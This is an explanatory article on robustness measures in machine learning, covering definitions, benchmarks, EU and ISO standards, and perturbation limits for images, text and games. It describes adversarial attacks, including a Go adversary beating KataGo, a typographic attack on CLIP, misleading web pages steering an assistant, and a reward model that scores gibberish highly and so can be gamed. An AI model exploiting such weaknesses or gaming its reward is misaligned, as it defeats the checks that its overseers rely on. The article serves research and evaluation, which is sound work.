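# Domain-general measures of machine-learning robustness: why they are sought and how they work

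## What does a robustness number measure?

In machine learning, robustness is a model's capacity to keep working when its inputs or surroundings change. A model is a program that has learned from examples to do a task, such as naming the object in a photograph or transcribing speech. Developers usually test it on examples that resemble the ones it learned from, and a high score can mislead them about how it will perform in other conditions. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a system that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, but could not grade many of the images in a field study in Thailand because the lighting was poor. The paper also mentions researchers who disabled part of a self-driving car's vision by placing a coloured patch in the scene. Robustness covers both accidental changes, like the poor lighting, and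 deliberate attacks, like the patch.

Researchers measure robustness to compare models and to check whether a defence works. Most of the familiar measures were developed for image classification, which is only one domain, meaning one kind of data together with a task. Speech recognition and game playing are other domains. A domain-general measure of robustness would have a definition and scale that hold in more than one domain. Whether anyone can build such a measure depends a good deal on what the existing numbers measure.

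### What a robustness claim has to name

There is no settled meaning to start from. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, summarised 380 papers and concluded that the notion is ill-defined, with subfields approaching it from different viewpoints. Freiesleben and Grote offer a common form for all of them. They call the thing that should stay stable the robustness target, and the thing that changes the robustness modifier. The range of changes under consideration is the modifier domain (a different use of "domain" from the one above), and the amount by which the target may move is the target tolerance. A target is robust to a modifier if no relevant change within the modifier domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols:

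d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every m in the modifier domain

Here T is the target as it stands, Tₘ is the target after someone sets the modifier to m, d is a distance between the two, and α is the tolerance.

For the eye scans, the target might be the share of scans that the system grades correctly, and the modifier might be the lighting. The modifier domain might range from the light in a bright hospital room to that in a dim clinic, and the tolerance might be two percentage points. The right tolerance depends on the use. Freiesleben and Grote would allow less deviation in a tool that supports clinical decisions than in a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A robustness claim is about what would happen to the target if the modifier changed, so nobody has to carry out every change in the domain.

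Definitions that do not specify these parts are hard to apply. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards under the European Union's AI Act, describes an existing standard that requires a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. *Lost in Vagueness* criticizes abstract definitions for not specifying which performance must be stable, or how stable. Requiring stability under "any circumstances" is also too strict, because hardly any target is stable under every change that could affect it.

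The target can be something other than accuracy. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which show a person an altered version of their case that would have received the other decision. The target is the explanation's validity, and the modifier is the model itself, which its owner may later replace. The measure is the probability that the explanation stays valid under a replacement drawn from a stated family of models, so the tester still has to specify which replacements count.

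Taken literally, Freiesleben and Grote's definition gives a yes-or-no answer. To get a number, a tester fixes every part of the definition but one and reports the remaining one. If the range of changes is fixed, the tester reports the loss of performance, and if the allowed loss is fixed, the tester reports how large a change the model can withstand.

### The basic quantities

In an invented example, classifier A labels nine of ten test photographs correctly. Its clean score, meaning its performance before any change, is 90%.

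A perturbation is a change to a single input. A photograph is stored as a list of brightness values, here from 0 to 255, so a perturbation is a list of small additions and subtractions. Its size depends on which formula is used from a family called ℓp norms. ℓ0 counts how many values changed, ℓ2 is the ordinary straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any one value. The example uses ℓ∞, measured in brightness steps.

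Now suppose we know, for each photograph, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes A label it wrongly. The size is 0 for the photograph that A already gets wrong, and 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 9, 12 and 20 for the other nine. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the size of the largest perturbation the test allows an attacker to make, and here it is 8.

| Quantity | Formula | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|
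| Clean score | share of inputs with f(x) = y | 90% |
| Smallest perturbation | s(x) = smallest ‖δ‖ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y | 0 to 20 steps |
| Robust accuracy at ε | share of inputs with s(x) > ε | 30% |
| Drop in accuracy | clean score − accuracy under the change | 60 points |
| Attack success rate | successful attacks ÷ attempted attacks | 6 of 9, or 67% |

In the formulas, f(x) is the label the classifier gives to input x, y is the correct label, δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖ is its size. Robust accuracy is 30% because only three photographs need a change larger than 8. The attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. A tester who also attacks the photograph A already gets wrong, and counts it as a success, would report 70%. Outside classification there may be no correct label, in which case someone has to judge whether the attack produced the unwanted behaviour.

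In practice, testers don't know the smallest perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that computing exact robust accuracy is generally intractable, so testers run attacks, which are search procedures for a harmful perturbation, and count what they find. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because an attack can miss a harmful perturbation that exists. If an attack on A missed two of the six breakable photographs, the tester would report a robust accuracy of 50% instead of 30%. Mathematical certificates provide a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

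The gap can mislead even careful researchers. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) retrained a network for reading handwritten digits on adversarial examples found by one search algorithm. The network had become more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with their own, more accurate one.

### Worst case and average case

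Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, since a single harmful perturbation anywhere within the budget is enough to lose the photograph. An average-case measure draws changes from some stated distribution and averages the score over them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruptions such as blur and fog in this way:

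corruption robustness = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

P is the probability of a correct answer on a corrupted test input, and the average should weight each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world.

Average-case and worst-case measures can give almost opposite results for the same model. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and tested them by changing each pixel value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps (8/255 in ℓ∞). They measured the average case with 100 random changes per picture and the worst case with an attack.

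| Training method | Clean score | Random changes | Attack | Pictures that survive at least 99% of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Adversarial (on attacked pictures) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| Probabilistic (Robey and colleagues' method) | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

The ordinary classifier loses about three points of accuracy under random changes and nearly all its accuracy against an attacker limited to changes of the same size. One explanation, for which Robey and colleagues cite earlier work, is that harmful perturbations fill only a small part of the permitted space, so random sampling rarely finds them but a directed search does. Their method scores best of the three classifiers under random changes and worst under attack, so the ranking depends on the measure.

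Which measure to use depends mainly on whether someone is trying to make the model fail. Robey and colleagues object that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events and so loses accuracy on clean data. That objection seems right for noise from a cheap camera, but it is weak where somebody gains by finding the rare event. Average-case figures have their own weakness because they depend on the distribution the tester chose.

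Some measures fall between the average case and the worst case. The measure in the table's last column requires the answer for a picture to stay the same under most changes, but not all. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies an attacker who can search freely, but only within a randomly chosen subset of directions. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) relates the average case to the worst case for a single input. The average-case measure is the probability that the answer stays the same under noise, and the worst-case test checks only whether that probability is below one.

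### Perturbations and distribution shifts

A perturbation alters a particular input, for example by adding noise to a photograph, so there are two versions of the same input to compare. A distribution shift is a difference between the population of inputs a model trained on and the population it meets later. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) separates natural shifts, where the test images are unmodified, from synthetic shifts, where testers alter existing images. One of the paper's natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used to build the test set of ImageNet, the field's large standard collection.

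The line between perturbing inputs and changing the population is not sharp. Adding fog to every test photograph does both, but a tester can still measure how much each foggy photograph differs from its original. The photographs in ImageNetV2 have no originals to compare against, so the tester can report the loss of accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 but not the size of a perturbation.

Results for one kind of change are also weak evidence about the other. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and often found little or no transfer of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. Sometimes improving one kind of robustness reduces another. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) discusses earlier work in which training against attacks made models rely more on misleading cues, such as the background behind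 a bird, and so perform worse once those cues stopped matching the label. In the paper's own analysis, which uses a simplified mathematical model and synthetic data, ℓ∞ perturbations in training can help when the misleading cue is only moderately common.

Even a simple drop in accuracy needs careful interpretation. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first loses 5, but the second is still more accurate after the shift. They call the first model more robust. Researchers disagree about how to adjust the drop for a model's accuracy before the shift.

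### The two sides of the number

Each of these quantities relates a size of change to a loss of performance. Robust accuracy is the performance that remains when the size of change is fixed. The smallest perturbation is the size of change needed to alter one answer. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) averages that size over all inputs to give each classifier a single figure. Bastani and colleagues separately measure how often a change within the budget flips the answer and, when such a change exists, how large the smallest one is on average.

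A second invented classifier, B, shows why one figure is not enough. B labels eight of the same ten photographs correctly, and the smallest perturbations that make it mislabel those eight are 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8 steps.

| Budget (brightness steps) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of A | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% |
| Robust accuracy of B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

B does much better than A when the attacker has a budget of 4, but gets every photograph wrong at a budget of 8. With the larger budget, the attacker makes A misclassify six of the nine photographs it otherwise gets right, and B all eight. A fails less often at that budget, but the changes that make it fail are smaller, averaging 3.3 steps compared with 7.1 for B.

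Real models behave like this too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, plot robust accuracy against the budget for published defences, and the curves cross. When they moved the budget away from its usual value, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking, and all ten ImageNet models shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞. They argue that robustness is a function of the budget rather than a single point. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) had already recommended using whole curves and shown that a suitable budget depends on the data.

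A curve is enough to compare robustness within one domain, as long as everyone accepts the same norm, but between domains the axes themselves differ. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives a very general definition, meant for systems and algorithms of any kind, in which the deviation in performance must stay below l × ε for changes of size up to ε. The factor l converts the size of a change into a limit on the deviation, so it has units, which for classifier A would be points of accuracy per brightness step. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) measures how much the forecasting error grows when the input readings are damaged, on a severity scale from 0 to 1 for each type of fault. If a forecaster's error grows by 40% at severity 0.5, we can't say whether it is more robust than A, which lost 60 points at 8 steps, because error growth and lost accuracy are different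 quantities and nobody has established that half-severity sensor damage is as harsh as 8 steps of brightness. A comparison between domains needs a common scale for the loss and another for the size of the change.

### How images supplied the standard tests

Speech researchers had long tested their systems with street noise and background chatter. Work on image classifiers focused so heavily on attacks that people often used "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, as Hendrycks and Dietterich noted in 2019. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, instead applies 15 types of corruption, including blur, snow and pixelation, at five severities each.

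For attacks, Croce and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which uses a fixed suite of four attacks and fixed limits on how much they can change a picture. The limits are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They come from earlier papers, whose authors chose them so that a picture's true label should stay the same. That reasoning suits pictures, where a person can check the label by looking, but the limits do not carry over to text, tables, sound or games. The limits also don't cover every attack on pictures. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, point out that adding sunglasses to a face is a different test from slightly distorting its pixels.

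The leaderboard made progress easy to follow. In 2021, its best CIFAR-10 entry under the ℓ∞ budget had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. By the time Bunzel (2026) examined 186 RobustBench models in *VanillaBench*, the figure had risen to 75.28%. The model that achieved it had a clean accuracy of 93.6%, about six points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Bunzel reports this loss in clean accuracy alongside the robust accuracy and does not combine them into one score, arguing that the trade-off has two dimensions.

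## Why look for a measure that is not tied to images?

AI safety researchers, regulators and the engineers who certify aircraft and trains have all asked for better robustness measures, but for different purposes. Some purposes need a common scale for scoring both image classifiers and game-playing systems. Others need only a common procedure that testers can follow in any domain, which is much easier to provide.

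### Evidence from images may not carry over

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that image classification is a "poor proxy" for future advanced AI systems and that ℓp perturbations are a limited threat model. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may do. In the ℓp threat model, the attacker wants a wrong label and may change each input only slightly.

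FAR.AI worries most about AI systems that help to train or check other AI systems. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. Training reinforces answers that score well, even if they do so only because the reward model is mistaken. FAR.AI notes that reward models for text give high scores to some gibberish. Robust accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to how often that will happen, partly because gibberish isn't a slightly altered version of a good answer.

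The main evidence comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move, and more search helped only up to a point. One early adversary lost once KataGo searched 32 positions per move, but a later one still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million, though about 2,000 is enough for strongly superhuman play. The researchers chose Go because they expected attacks to be difficult, since Go programs are built to beat opponents.

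Robust accuracy can't describe this result, because the adversary plays legal moves and so has no original input to alter and no perturbation budget to stay within. The researchers instead reported a win rate at a given amount of search. Image research did anticipate the outcome in a general way, since image classifiers with excellent clean scores also fail under attack. Image results seem to be fair evidence that a capable system will have exploitable weaknesses, but poor evidence of how serious or hard to find those weaknesses are. FAR.AI concedes that Go may be unrepresentative too, though it cites a 2022 study in which language models remained exploitable after a lot of training against attacks.

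The complaint about ℓp perturbations is partly separate from the complaint about images. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that a malware author needs a program that gets past the detector, not one that looks almost identical to a harmless program. Somebody trying to evade a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Researchers could address rotation by testing image classifiers against more kinds of attack, but that would do nothing for malware or Go. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that simplified problems help research progress, and object only to relying too heavily on one of them.

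FAR.AI wrote in 2023 that most research on attacks concentrated on images. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, says the same of current methods and benchmarks, but only in passing and without counting papers. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that work with tables, such as credit records. They report that research on attacks against images, text and audio has matured and has well-established surveys, while work on tables is scattered among applications like intrusion detection and spam filtering. They knew of no earlier review that covered tables as a whole. Attack research has therefore spread well beyond images, though unevenly. Researchers have also carried image methods over to other data, and Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that applying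 them directly to tables often produces unrealistic records.

### Is robustness keeping up with capability?

FAR.AI also wants researchers to look for scaling laws for robustness. A scaling law is a formula relating a model's performance to its size, its data or the computing power that went into training it. A common form is:

error = a × C⁻ᵇ

A scaling law can be written as error = aC^(−b), where C is the computing power and a and b are constants fitted to the results. On a graph with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with steepness b. Researchers had found scaling laws for ordinary performance in language, image generation and board games, but FAR.AI knew of no quantitative ones for robustness in 2023. If error under attack follows the same form with a different steepness, b′, then the ratio of error under attack to clean error is proportional to C^(b − b′).

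In an invented example, computing power grows a hundredfold and clean error falls from 10% to 1%. Error under attack starts at 60%.

| Robustness trend | Error under attack | Ratio to clean error | Difference from clean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallower than capability | 60% → 30% | 6 → 30 | 50 → 29 points |
| Equal | 60% → 6% | 6 → 6 | 50 → 5 points |
| Steeper | 60% → 3% | 6 → 3 | 50 → 2 points |

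FAR.AI finds the shallower trend concerning because the gap between systems' capabilities and their robustness would widen as they improved. An equal trend would suggest that the balance between attackers and defenders stays roughly the same. With a steeper trend, further progress could close the gap, although error under attack can never fall below clean error because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged.

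The values in the last column of the table shrink in all three cases, so a researcher who subtracted one error from the other would report an improvement even for the trend that FAR.AI fears. The conclusion can therefore depend on the choice of scale even within a single domain.

The answer matters to FAR.AI's forecasts. In 2023 it gave a subjective probability of 20% that somebody would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that this would happen afterwards and 35% that it would never happen. A measured trend would be better evidence than these estimates. For images, FAR.AI suggested comparing the record for clean accuracy over time with the record on the RobustBench leaderboard. The error under attack of the leaderboard's best CIFAR-10 entry fell by about a quarter between 2021 and Bunzel's 2026 analysis. FAR.AI also cites a study in which deeper networks gained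 robust accuracy with little change in clean accuracy, and another in which extra unlabelled images helped robust accuracy more than clean accuracy. Both studies hint that robust accuracy improves faster than clean accuracy, but only for image classifiers.

Comparing trends across domains may not require the same measure in each one. Changing the unit of measurement moves a line on a logarithmic graph up or down without changing its steepness. Researchers could therefore fit one trend for Go and another for speech recognition, and compare the slopes without knowing how to convert Go moves into decibels. They would still have to agree on the kind of quantity to measure. If one team measured perturbations by distance and another by squared distance, the second team's slope would be twice as steep for the same models.

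Trends in robustness are hard to interpret because attackers also improve. FAR.AI expects that the systems of 2040 could resist the attacks of 2020 and still be vulnerable to newer ones, so a test with fixed attacks would show false progress. Some researchers therefore measure the resources an attack requires. Rising scores can also reflect better general performance on the task without any greater resistance to change.

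### Systems that take several kinds of input

Some models span more than one domain. FAR.AI gives the example of a typographic attack on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with descriptions. An attacker can fool the model without any code by putting misleading writing in a picture. This works because CLIP processes written words in images as well as objects. Tests that slightly change pixels or alter typed text would miss the attack.

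Measures tied to one type of input are also hard to combine for software that acts on a person's behalf. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a digital assistant that can book flights with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. Suppose the assistant takes a spoken request and then reads airline websites. A tester could measure its robustness to street noise and to misleading web pages, but the average of the two figures would describe the assistant poorly, because an attacker can target whichever is weaker. A more useful measure would be how often the customer gets the right flight.

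That gives a common scale for the loss, whatever kind of input went wrong, but not for the size of the change, because street noise and a misleading sentence have no unit in common. FAR.AI's criterion for solving adversarial robustness is also based on loss. The criterion is that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, while smaller losses are acceptable, such as an attacker tricking the system into giving up 10% more in a trade. This would apply to any kind of system, but nobody can test it by causing catastrophes, so testers would still need a milder measure as a substitute.

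### Rules for many domains at once

Legislators can't write a separate law for every kind of data. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They include biometric systems and some AI in products that already need outside approval. Article 15 of the Act requires all of them to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

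Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a metric for robustness, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology authorities. One paragraph of the article covers faults and errors, and another covers attacks, treating adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) analyse the difficulties of applying these provisions. They hope to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research before others set the standards and benchmarks.

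The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under existing safety law. Legislators' reasons included the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity as separate areas. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, recommends requirements that apply across sectors and types of system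 as far as possible. It also warns that standards may be unable to prescribe how to measure robustness for every system.

Robustness is among the later parts of this work. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) described exceptional, temporary measures to speed up drafting. By July 2026 the quality management standard had been published (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026), and a draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), had gone to members for comment in May. Robustness began in a joint project with accuracy but is now a separate project. DIN, the German standards body, gives a start date of May 2025 for the joint project (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and 4 August 2026 for the robustness project, about 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply.

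The international bodies ISO and IEC have got further with their 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the type of model behind most modern AI. ISO/IEC (2021) gives an overview of methods, and ISO/IEC (2023) covers mathematical proofs of robustness. A third part, ISO/IEC (2025), covers statistical testing. Voting on that draft has closed, but ISO/IEC still lists it as under development.

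The statistical draft is meant for text, speech, images, time series and tables. An organisation first describes the conditions in which it intends the system to work and the changes the system should withstand, such as power-line noise in heart recordings, accents in speech or worn sensors in a factory. It then chooses a performance metric that suits the task and sets a threshold for how large a drop it will accept. Finally, it measures performance with and without the changes, and the system counts as robust to them if the drop is below the threshold. In another version of the method, the tester alters individual inputs, for instance by swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and counts how many fail.

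The draft is much less general about deliberate attacks. It suggests measuring the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation, which is the usual test for image classifiers, but doesn't explain how to set that maximum for speech or tabular data. It also counts resistance to attack as part of robustness, whereas Article 15 puts it under cybersecurity, so a robustness result under Article 15 may cover less than one under the draft.

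Engineers in safety-critical industries have asked for metrics for comparing the robustness of machine-learning systems, and for better ways to judge how similar two inputs are. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues made this request in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which they wrote for a working group that included Airbus, the French railway company SNCF and Renault. They observe that papers on attacks often report how many adversarial examples were found within a given distance of the test inputs, and they call this unacceptable for critical systems. Their request covers only systems that finish learning before they go into service, and it excludes cyberattacks.

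None of this shows that regulators need a universal scale. An inspector has to decide whether a train's obstacle detector and a fingerprint reader are each robust enough for their purpose, and a common procedure is sufficient for that. The inspector has little reason to ask whether one is more robust than the other.

### The case against a general measure

Some of the same sources contain an argument against looking for a single number. A robustness claim has to specify what should stay stable, under which changes and by how much, and all of that depends on how the system will be used. Delseny and colleagues describe metrics as the analyst's choices rather than properties of the world. They add that the perturbations in every test come from a range someone chose, even when the individual perturbations are random.

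An example in the ISO/IEC draft shows how much the result can depend on the user. A speech recogniser is designed for equal numbers of men and women, but a customer uses it where 80% of speakers are men. Suppose, using invented figures, that it transcribes 95% of men's sentences correctly and 85% of women's. Its expected score is 90%, but this customer will see 93%, and a customer whose speakers are 80% women will see 87%. A single advertised score would therefore mislead at least one of them.

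A combined score can also hide a trade-off. FAR.AI cites work showing that increasing resistance to ℓp perturbations can reduce resistance to spatial changes such as rotation. A developer could raise the overall average by improving the first and neglecting the second, which would leave a buyer whose cameras sometimes hang crooked worse off. Developers would have a reason to do this if regulators set a pass mark for the average.

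Defenders of general measures can reply that a shared method doesn't require a shared threshold. The ISO/IEC draft already uses the same procedure for every kind of data, but has the organisation set each threshold according to the task, the domain and the use. DIN describes the earlier European project in similar terms, with general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular domains. This seems to answer the objection as far as regulation goes, because no one has to treat a five-point loss in a spam filter as equivalent to the same loss in a braking system.

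The draft lets the organisation under test choose its own threshold. The organisation must justify the threshold in writing, but the draft sets no limit on it. One company could allow a drop of 2 points and a competitor 15, and both could call their products robust. A buyer would need to see the measured drop and the test conditions as well as the verdict.

The reply also does little to answer FAR.AI's question about trends. Passes and failures against different thresholds can't show whether robustness is keeping up with capability, since a system may pass only because someone relaxed the threshold. To track the trend, researchers need the underlying measurements and need to know that they are comparable across systems.

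## Why do image perturbation limits not carry over to text, tables, sound and games?

An ℓp budget, such as RobustBench's 8/255 for CIFAR-10 pictures, assumes that the numbers in the input share one scale, so a change of a given size means much the same for any of them. It also assumes that small changes don't alter the correct answer, and that every list of numbers close to the original is an input the model could really receive. Photographs satisfy these assumptions fairly well, but text, tables, sound and games each break at least one, so testers in those domains measure changes differently.

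| Domain | Usual measure of a change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters or words edited, or estimated similarity of meaning | One edit can reverse the meaning |
| Tables | Distance after rescaling, or columns changed | Units differ, and many nearby rows are impossible |
| Sound | Signal-to-noise ratio in decibels | Equal amounts of noise can be faint or obvious |
| Graphs | Links added or removed | A few links can change the correct answer |
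| Games | No obvious measure | There is no original input to stay close to |

### Pictures of different sizes

Budgets are hard to transfer even from one picture to another. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget ε. If the picture has d values, the ℓ2 length of the change is:

‖δ‖₂ = ε√d

A 32×32 colour picture, the size used in CIFAR-10, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to 8/255, the whole change can have a Euclidean length of up to about 1.7. A 224×224 colour picture, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so the same limit per value allows a length of up to about 12.2.

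Fixing the ℓ2 length has the opposite effect. RobustBench's ℓ2 limit of 0.5, spread evenly over the small picture, changes each value by 2.3 brightness steps. Spread over the large picture, it changes each value by a third of a step, which disappears when software rounds the values to whole steps. An attacker could also apply the entire 0.5 to one value and change it by 127 steps. Fixing the ℓ∞ limit gives the attacker of the large picture 49 times as many values to adjust, though it seems more natural because a faint tint doesn't become easier to see when a picture has more pixels.

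### Small changes that alter the right answer

Some common perturbation budgets for images are large enough for an attacker to change the true label. Researchers often used ℓ∞ budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) took 100 of these digits and looked for changes within the budget that would make people see a different digit. They counted a change as successful if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new label.

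| ℓ∞ budget | Success of automated search | Success of changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the altered digits, its labels matched people's labels 60% of the time when the automated search made the changes and 12% of the time when people made them. If a change turns a 3 into a 5, a model guaranteed to keep answering "3" will be wrong, but robust accuracy still counts its answer as correct.

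No single perturbation budget suits every input, because each input has its own smallest change that alters the true label. A budget below that size excludes larger, harmless changes that the model should withstand, while under a budget above it the model can be rewarded for keeping its answer after the true label has changed.

A better distance than ℓp would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect one is as hard as solving the task itself. They call a distance aligned with a task if inputs with the same true label are always closer together than inputs with different labels. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every input correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. This result is discouraging for attempts to define one meaningful distance for all domains, but it concerns perfect alignment over all inputs. A tester may need only a distance that works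 for small changes around the test examples.

The MNIST result is also weaker evidence about colour photographs, where the usual limit of 8/255 is about a tenth of the 0.3 used for MNIST. In one ImageNet example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, which is longer than any change the 8/255 limit allows on a 224×224 picture. They expect the problem to appear in colour photographs once models can withstand larger changes.

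### Text

Text has no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel. A computer may store each word as a number, but adding a little to that number produces an unrelated word. Testers therefore count edits, for example with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another. But one edit can reverse a text's meaning, as when "The brakes are now safe" becomes "The brakes are not safe".

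Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give the example of changing Shakespeare's "summer's day" to "winter's day", which replaces one word but changes the meaning. They propose that an attack on text should meet up to four kinds of limit, depending on its purpose: it keeps the meaning, stays grammatical, changes few characters and doesn't look suspicious. An edit that keeps the meaning usually keeps the correct answer too. An exception is when the task is to tell modern English from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct answer without changing the meaning.

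Many attacks replace words with supposed synonyms and use another model to estimate whether the meaning is the same. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether two such attacks preserved meaning, with 4 meaning "agree". The attacks averaged 3.28 and 2.70. When they tightened the similarity limits to match human judgement and added a grammar checker, the success rate of one attack fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter limits may also have blocked some acceptable changes, but much of the measured vulnerability seems to have come from limits that were too loose.

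In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews of films and services, some of them altered by one of nine word-replacement attacks. Readers gave the original label, positive or negative, to 71.86% of the attacked texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. Because readers disagreed with some of the original labels even without an attack, the attacks account for a loss of about 17 percentage points. Readers chose the original label for 87.5% of the texts altered by one attack but only 55.4% of those altered by each of two others, when guessing would give 50%.

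The study found no correlation between the number of words changed and whether readers kept the original label, though texts with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear. The number of changed words is therefore a reasonable guide to how noticeable an attack is, but a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed, which is what limits on image perturbations are meant to control. The texts had at most 50 words and came from one kind of task, so the results may differ for longer documents or other tasks.

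Automatic estimates of meaning can fail badly too. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a competition in which six teams attacked misinformation detectors. An automatic score multiplied three measures: whether the detector changed its answer, how similar the altered text was in meaning to the original according to a language model, and how similar the characters were. The organisers also had people compare the altered text with the original for 100 successful attacks per team on a fact-checking model.

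| Team | Main kind of change | Automatic meaning score | Meaning kept, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.89 | 99% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, word swaps | 0.78 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | Split words, look-alike characters | 0.75 | 62% |
| Palöri | Word swaps | 0.68 | 14% |
| OpenFact | Word swaps | 0.82 | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Word swaps and removals | 0.84 | 7% |

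The automatic measure scored TextTrojaners' texts almost as high as SINAI's for preserving meaning. OpenFact and TextTrojaners, the top two teams in the overall automatic ranking, came last with the human judges. Fact-checking is a demanding case because changing 1990 to 1991 makes a different claim, and the judges had instructions to count that as a change of meaning. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another. Even so, the gap between 7% and 99% is too large for strict marking to explain.

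*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), a later paper on the TextTrojaners method, reports that judges found 63% of the texts had changed in meaning and 30% were nonsense. The method picks replacement words that fit the context, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym. It also deletes words, which probably explains much of the nonsense.

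Human checks would be a better basis for a text budget if researchers ran them the same way. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small check on financial sentences in which two attacks kept the true label 59% and 50% of the time. The paper warns that such rates vary widely between studies because there is no standard procedure. The instructions, the strictness of the judges and the choice of texts all affect the result.

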